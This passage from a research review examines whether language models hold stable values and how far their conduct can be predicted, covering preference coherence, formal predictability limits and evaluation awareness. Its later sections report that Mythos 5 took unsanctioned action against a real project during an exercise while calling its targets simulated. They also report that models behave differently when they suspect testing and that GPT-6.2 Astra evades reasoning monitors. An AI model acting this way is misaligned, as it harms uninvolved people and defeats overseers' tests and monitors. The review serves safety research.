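A model can also be inconsistent within a single task. A driver who parks farther away to avoid blocking one car should also do so to avoid blocking two. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested language models for this kind of consistency. They turned statements from the study by Mazeika and colleagues into ladders of seven versions each, from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.

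The researchers kept 100 ladders whose order another language model had confirmed. They compared every version in each ladder with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, each showing one ladder's win rates against one statement. A curve passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but the curve fails if the fifth is 48% instead of 65%, because that is lower than the fourth.

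When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, but on average only 59.5% of their curves passed. So a model may prefer an excellent generator to a good one, and a good one to some third option, yet still choose the third option over the excellent generator more often than it should.

Reasoning before answering often helped. The table gives the share of curves that passed and the share in which choices followed the ladder closely enough to rule out chance.

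| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Followed the ladder, no reasoning | Followed the ladder, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

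The gain was largest for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models, which overtook the full-sized model without reasoning, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. Size didn't predict coherence either. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much less capable model, passed 60% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherent values emerge with scale. They add that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

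The test has a loophole, because a flat curve always passes. For example, if a model would choose a cure for cancer over any generator, the generator's win rate is zero on every rung. In all six models, reasoning lowered the share of curves that followed the ladder, so it may have produced more flat curves. That could explain the small gains of Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super, but probably not all of GPT-5.4 Nano's 33-point gain.

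The test is also very strict. A version of GLM-4.5 without any training as an assistant passed only 10.1% of the time, but the best-fitting curve without reversals explained 96% of the variation in its win rates, so most of its failures must have been small dips. The results show that models respond to how good an outcome is, but their responses don't form an exact ranking. Whether that matters depends on how precisely someone needs to predict the models' choices.

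### Smells, scenery and longer answers

People's moral choices can depend on trivial circumstances. In experiments, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful, and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have the same weakness. Before a moral question, they placed a short story or picture of something like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and made sure that it had no bearing on the answer.

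In dilemmas where both options break some moral rule, the stories changed the probability of a model's choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama-3.2-3B became about 30 points less likely to do the right thing after an unpleasant story. The largest shift, 48 points, came when models judged other people's conduct.

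However, most of the drop in the clear-cut cases also occurred with neutral stories. Unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the right choice by at most 9 points more, so any extra text seems to disturb a small model. There is better evidence that mood matters when models judge other people. In those cases, unpleasant stories made Gemma-3-4B 53 points more likely to call an action wrong than neutral stories did.

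Three of the four models that read these stories had only three or four billion parameters, and the fourth was GPT-4.1, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. The results also don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found that unrelated text left the utilities they measured intact, because a ranking fitted to thousands of choices can stay much the same while the probability of a particular close choice changes a lot.

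The length of the answer may also matter. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave small open models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose her health status. In the short format, the model picked an action, and the researchers took the values behind that action as the ones it preferred, such as honesty over privacy. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference, and the researchers treated values that appeared earlier as more important.

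The two rankings of values were only weakly correlated. Rankings from 5 arguments also agreed poorly with those from 10 or 20. Training the models as assistants made them only modestly more consistent.

The low correlation between short and long answers is weaker evidence that values depend on format than it appears, because the two measures differ in more than length. The value that decides a dilemma may not be the first one a model mentions. For example, a driver may park considerately because she dislikes quarrels, but begin her explanation with fairness. Noise also lowers the correlation. OLMo, one of the five model families, gave inconsistent long answers even when Nair and Wang repeated the same question, so its short and long answers could not have agreed closely whatever it valued.

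### Stated reasons and actual choices

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the reason a model gives for a choice with the reason that best explains it. Models were given two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, so a drug might have high efficacy but low safety. The model chose one and named the attribute that mattered most.

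For each model and type of decision, the researchers then fitted a weight to every attribute. If d is option A's level on an attribute minus option B's, the log-odds of choosing A are the sum of weight × d over all attributes, plus a constant for any general tendency to pick A. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety 0.8, and drug A is one level more effective but two levels less safe. Efficacy contributes +2 and safety −1.6. Ignoring the constant, the sum is 0.4, so the model should pick A about 60% of the time. When it does, the researchers infer that efficacy is the reason.

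The fitted weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred reason only 61.0% of the time.

Some of the mismatch is harmless. In the quarter of cases where two attributes contributed almost equally, the model named a different attribute from the one inferred from its choices 42% of the time, compared with 11% where one attribute was clearly ahead. Freedman and Toni also tested 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons conflicted by removing one attribute from the description. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36%. So the stated reason often had some influence, but the model's choices were the better guide to its reasons.

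The weights describe priorities within one type of decision. Safety was an attribute of both drugs and policies, but the researchers fitted weights to the two sets of decisions separately, so their main results don't test whether a model that puts safety first when choosing drugs also puts it first when choosing policies.

#### Preferences that don't motivate

If a model really prefers one outcome to another, we might expect it to work harder to bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models then judged the work without knowing which third the outcome came from.

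| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out two explanations for that result, that the models were already doing their best and that the judges couldn't recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that it will pursue those outcomes elsewhere.

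That conclusion is fair for prizes of this kind, but the last row shows that models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so consequences can affect the work. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, whereas the preferred outcomes came from rankings that nobody had trained on purpose. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed, or recognised the offer as a test.

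#### Preferences that appear uninvited

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that language models' preferences affected tasks where they should have been irrelevant. In one task, a user wants an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet with a friend will send money to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain number or, in another version, below it. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one case where an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its assumptions several times and settled on 36 million, while stating that it was ignoring the bet.

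Another experiment comes closer to testing for lasting values because it compares two tasks. Betley and colleagues first asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they liked. The preference persisted even when the model had a clock it could have used to make a random choice.

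Models favoured their own developers less consistently. Claude models rated a collapse in AI investment as less likely when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, which develops Claude, than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. But in a grading task, an agent built on GPT models gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from GPT-4o than to those labelled Claude Opus 3, in one of two datasets, although a single language model had written all the answers. The Claude agent did the reverse. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from the Claude agent but not from the GPT agent.

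In an exploratory experiment, agents also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but an agent that sends money to somebody it favours is carrying out the preferred act itself, while the agent writing an essay only earns a distant reward for unrelated work. Similarly, a driver who never blocks her neighbours may not park more neatly because a charity she likes will receive a donation.

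Betley and colleagues tested newer models than the other studies here, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. They warn that many of the biases are small, and they don't assume a model will act on the same values in every context. An unbiased answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have set a preference aside or never had one.

A gap between preference and action can also have a more mundane cause, which is that the agent fails to use information it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied agents moving through mazes drawn as text. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each move was worth, and examined the agents' internal activity to see what information was available. The agents often represented the maze and the worth of the moves more reliably than their behaviour suggested. An agent that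 takes a poor step may therefore have had the information it needed, and observing the step alone won't show why the agent didn't use it.

### Which values held

The most stable preferences in these studies are broad ones, such as lives over money, money over debt, and concern for others. Models are much less consistent about how to rank similar goods, including the lives of people in different regions. In the terms of the previous section, each model has a small average shift and a larger interaction with context, and the interaction is concentrated in certain subjects. Trhlik and colleagues' results for the 50 outcomes show where:

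| Subject | Average change in rank between contexts | Changes too large to be chance |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% |
| Power for AI systems | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

The ranking of world events is stable partly because it includes extremes such as nuclear war, which a change of context is unlikely to move past any other event. The outcomes about human life are one death averted, or one year of life added, in each of seven regions. These are close in value, so a slight change in how a model weighs two regions is enough to reorder them.

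Small changes can still matter. When writing school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only the plain question would have missed these rankings.

Ajayi and colleagues seem to find the opposite about life. Their ladders about life and species were the most coherent, passing 68% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it. Ladders about personal freedom (38% and 39%) and religion (40% and 43%) were the least coherent. The two results are compatible, because a model can reliably prefer a better outcome for living things to a worse one and still be inconsistent about whose lives come first. The comparison between subjects is fragile, though, because it relies on four ladders about life and species,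 three about personal freedom and one about religion.

The largest survey of this kind is *Do LLMs Have Values?*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They asked 106 models questions based on Schwartz's ten values in 625 situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. Universalism and benevolence, the two values concerned with the welfare of others, barely changed across situations, while power, stimulation and hedonism changed most. Reasoning before answering made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic pressure, norms and hierarchy, but 13% more responsive to risk.

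This agrees with the idea that developers have trained concern for others deeply into their models, but a model that gives socially desirable answers would look just as consistent. For stimulation or power, no single answer is the desirable one, so a model's answers are more likely to depend on the situation. Zhang and colleagues varied the situation a good deal but hardly varied the kind of task.

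*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes 1,200 simulated people in societies of language-model agents, each with a set of values that a user assigned. In all three models tested, fewer than half of the agents stayed faithful to those values. The agents mainly failed to adopt the values at the start, rather than losing them later through contact with others. The researchers suggest that a description of someone's background and culture is too weak to override the dispositions a model acquired in training. Agents with a persuasive communication style were the most likely to fail, with odds three to five times those of other agents.

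## Predicting conduct in situations not yet observed

Observers usually want to know an agent's lasting values to predict what it will do in new situations. Suppose the driver has run 100 errands without blocking anyone. A driver who blocked someone on 3% of errands would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record like this, so the observer can be fairly confident that this driver's true rate is below 3%. That estimate applies to the next errand if it comes from the same mix as the first 100, but not to the muddy field at the festival, because the mix contained nothing like it.

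Steady behaviour under some changes is also a poor guide to behaviour under others. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their text mazes and swapped the start with the goal, and none of these changes significantly affected how well the language model navigated. In their other mazes, a useless key influenced the model's choice of route, which an observer who had seen only the first tests might not have expected. Predictors that were invariant in training failed in new settings for a similar reason.

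The driver might also block someone in the field even though her values haven't changed. If she doesn't know that the gap in the hedge is the exit, she may park across it. The earlier results about predicting her behaviour in a third town assumed that she knew its roads.

### Known values, unknown beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict an agent whose aims are already known. The agent has a causal model of the world that the observer can't see. This model is a set of rules for how each quantity depends on others and on chance, and the agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to it. The agent is *grounded* if its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the setting where the observer has watched the agent.

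Circumstances then change. The *preference gap* between decisions B and A is

Δ = E[Y | change, B] − E[Y | change, A],

where Y is the utility, between 0 and 1, and the agent's own model supplies the expectations. The agent prefers B if Δ is positive. The observer considers every model that fits the observed results and finds the lowest Δ that any of them allows. If even that is above zero, the agent won't choose A. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one remains.

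In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for a disease, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients already have blood pressure at a particular level. The system knows how often each treatment works for patients at that level and for the others. It then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level.

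The table shows two models the system might have. Each divides patients into five equally common types, which differ in hidden traits such as fitness.

| Type | Already at the level? | What works without the second drug | What works with it, first model | What works with it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | no | B | neither | A |
| 3 | no | A | B | A |
| 4 | yes | both | both | both |
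| 5 | no | neither | B | A |

Both models fit the observed results perfectly because they make the same predictions when the second drug is not given. When it is given, the first model predicts success for 80% of patients on B and 20% on A, so the system would choose B. The second model predicts 40% on B and 80% on A, so the system would choose A.

The limits on Δ follow from counting. Among the 40% already at the level, B works for everyone and A for half, which gives B a known advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Nobody has seen the other 60% at that level. The system may believe that B would work for all of them and A for none, or the reverse, so this group could raise or lower B's advantage by up to 0.6. B's advantage over A is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B is at least −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Both limits are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

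In this example, the observer can rule out one treatment only when the other's known advantage is larger than the unseen share. If B still worked for everyone at the level and A for half, people at the level would have to make up more than two thirds of the patients observed. This is why an agent's conduct is easier to predict in common circumstances than in rare ones, even if its values never change.

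### What narrows the range, and what removes it

Observing the agent in several settings can tighten the limits. Suppose the new patients will take the second drug and also follow a special diet. In the original hospital, only 32% of patients have the right blood pressure and follow the diet. In another hospital, everyone takes the drug and 80% follow the diet. If B works for 75% of the second hospital's patients on the diet and A for 25%, B's known advantage of 0.4 exceeds the unseen share of 0.2, so the observer can rule out A. With the same success rates, the first hospital alone would give a known advantage of 0.16 and an unseen share of 0.68, so the observer could not rule out A.

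Theorem 2 in the paper covers such cases and lets the observer judge A in one setting and B in another, provided the agent's model is accurate in all the settings. It also shows that variety is useful when the settings already contain part of the coming change. Observing the agent in a hundred hospitals that have neither the drug nor the diet would tell the observer little more than observing it in one.

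The limits for the original example depend heavily on what else the observer can assume:

| What the observer knows | B's advantage is at least | A's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs match the observed results | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 10 percentage points | about −0.55 | about −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is usually 1 when Y is 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
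| 90% of a new population is at the level, for unknown reasons | about −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

The last row shows the case covered by Theorem 3, in which the agent learns that part of the world now works differently, but not how. For each decision, there is then a model that fits the data and favours that decision as strongly as possible, so no amount of past behaviour can rule any decision out. The row above shows that even a little information about the new population helps, although not enough to settle the choice here.

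The proxy row matters most for lasting values, because the agent's real aim may only resemble the one the observer has in mind. For example, the agent may have come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. Bellot and colleagues suppose that when the patient does well by the observer's measure, the agent's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. Most of the drop from −0.4 to −0.64 occurs because this assumption leaves open how the agent regards patients who do badly. Even with perfect agreement, the limit would be −0.6. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both limits are −1.

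Knowledge of how the world works can improve predictions more than extra data can. If the system knew that nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, it could treat the 40% as typical of everyone. It would then expect B to work for all patients on the second drug and A for half, so the observer could predict that it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind also tightens the limits.

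Some beliefs can't be inferred even when the situation stays the same. One example is whether an agent believes a decision is fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well under it as a member of another group. If outcomes range from 0 to 1 and people in the first group average 0.7, the agent may believe that membership of the other group would have changed that average by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range is always one unit wide and includes zero, so we can never infer from behaviour that an agent considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair.

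### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) seek a test, like a driving test, that any agent could take to show that it shares the tester's values. They prove that two questions can be enough to certify an agent in infinitely many environments.

The tester first scales her own reward for each state so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. She then builds two environments. In every state except the best and worst, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

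1. In the first environment, that probability is slightly below the tester's reward for the state. An agent with her values should stay everywhere.
2. In the second, it is slightly above. An agent with her values should gamble everywhere.

Suppose the tester estimates that the agent values a legal bay at 0.6, and she uses a margin of 0.05. An agent that stays when the probability is 0.55 and gambles when it is 0.65 must value the bay at between 0.55 and 0.65. Amin and Singh's search for an unknown reward used the same gambles but needed more experiments. The tester needs only two because she already has an estimate to check. As in their method, the agent must make a choice in every state in each experiment.

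The proof in *Value Alignment Verification* then turns close rewards into good behaviour. If the agent's reward is within m of the tester's in every state, the two differ by at most m/(1 − γ) about the total value of any policy. Choosing between two policies can double the error, so by the tester's standard the agent's choice falls short of the best by at most

2m / (1 − γ).

With m = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 1 out of a possible total of 10. The dynamics don't appear in the formula, so the guarantee holds however the roads are laid out. It weakens if the agent later has a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99, the same margin allows a shortfall of up to 10 out of a possible 100.

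The guarantee relies on strong assumptions:

- The agent maximises a single reward function without mistakes, and the function is the same during the test and afterwards.
- The agent knows the dynamics of every environment it enters.
- Later environments contain no states that were missing from the test.
- The tester can write down her own reward for every state and build any environment she likes.
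- She can see the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never reaches.

The agent must also prefer some states to others, because an agent that is indifferent between all states could give both right answers by chance and then do anything elsewhere.

Exact certification is impossible without access to the whole policy. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions is enough, because an agent that sometimes acts wrongly may still act rightly in every check. For example, an agent that acts wrongly 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there.

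More practical versions of the test work less well but can still be useful. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues generated tests from preferences between pairs of manoeuvres. With preferences from an artificial judge, the best tests classified agents perfectly, and one needed only six questions. In a pilot, a test generated from real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Brown and colleagues assume that the agent understands each new environment, so only its values are in doubt. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent's values are known but its understanding of the environment is not. A medical system that wants patients to recover exactly as much as the tester does could pass a test like the driving one, but she still wouldn't know which treatment it would choose for people on the second drug.

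### Agents that recognise a test

A learner driver may check her mirrors only while the examiner is in the car. All the observed tasks then share the circumstance of being tested, and the observer creates that circumstance. If an agent takes every observed task for a test, the share of observations in which it thinks it is acting for real is zero. The counting argument above then gives a lower limit of −1 for every preference gap between real-world decisions.

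OpenAI states that language models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, which check whether a model reliably acts as intended. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

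Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against a real software project unconnected with the exercise. In its reasoning, the model described the people involved as simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

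Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated replies to the model's commands. They point out that a model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks its targets are simulated, but better if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. In a wider set of simulated scenarios, later Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

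A task can influence whether a model believes its situation is real. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the project's maintainer was a real person, it often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. An observer who keeps only the runs in which the model took the situation to be real might therefore discard the ones in which the task influenced it most. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

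### What varied tests can still establish

Tests are better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. Even a fairly common failure can be missed if a test is repeated only a few times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs. At that rate, a set of five runs would contain no unsanctioned actions about 31% of the time.

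Varied tests can also show which circumstances affect behaviour. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding increasingly strong evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With stronger evidence, Mythos 5 said more often, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task instead of answering the question, it attacked as often as before. The attack rate fell sharply, to 3 of 25 runs, only when they added an explicit instruction not to attack.

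A method that looks for constant behaviour would find it here, but that would not show that the model had a lasting wish to harm people. The researchers think a drive to complete the task is a more likely explanation, though they say their evidence is indirect. The replays show that the model's answers to questions were a poor guide to what it would do in the middle of a long task. The same was true of most of the other models they tested.

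Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. If a test were an exact copy of real use, the agent would have no basis for behaving differently. A near copy gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the best possible detector, given an even mix of records from tests and real use, could classify 55% of them correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The agent's failure rate in real use could then be at most 10 percentage points higher than in tests. This limit is useful for a failure that occurs in half of all tests, but a failure that never occurs in tests could still occur in one of every ten real cases.

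Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They varied the scenarios, which the models couldn't reliably tell from records of real use, and found no confirmed sabotage. This is better evidence than a clean record in obvious tests, but it doesn't meet the standard in the previous paragraph. A better detector might identify tests that these models missed when asked, and the replays showed that a model's answers can differ from what guides its actions.

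### Evidence from inside the model

The medical system's choice can't be predicted from its behaviour alone, because two models of the world fit the same results. If researchers could find out which model the system has, they could predict its choice without seeing it treat a patient on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues hope that the limits they describe will encourage work on inferring agents' models of the world.

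A language model's written reasoning can sometimes provide this kind of evidence. In the wider set of scenarios, several models often stopped short of an attack. For some, the reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while for others, including Mythos 5, it was mainly about practical obstacles. The same restraint therefore supports different predictions for the two groups. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models in the second group might attack more often where attacking is easier.

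But written reasoning is also model output, and it may not reflect what drives the model's choices. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident at the company, which found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified its actions. Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 system card covers tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

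Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its descriptions of itself. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long from the activity of their maze-solving model. Before the model reasoned, its activity contained more of the map and longer plans, while afterwards it mostly concerned the next move. They conclude that researchers need such evidence in addition to behavioural tests to understand how an agent pursues its goals.

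Researchers use tasks they have already observed to train and check a program that reads a model's internal activity, so they can only predict how accurate the program will be in a new situation. It is most useful for choosing the next test. If a model's reasoning or internal activity suggests that only an obstacle is holding it back, researchers can remove the obstacle in a simulation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.
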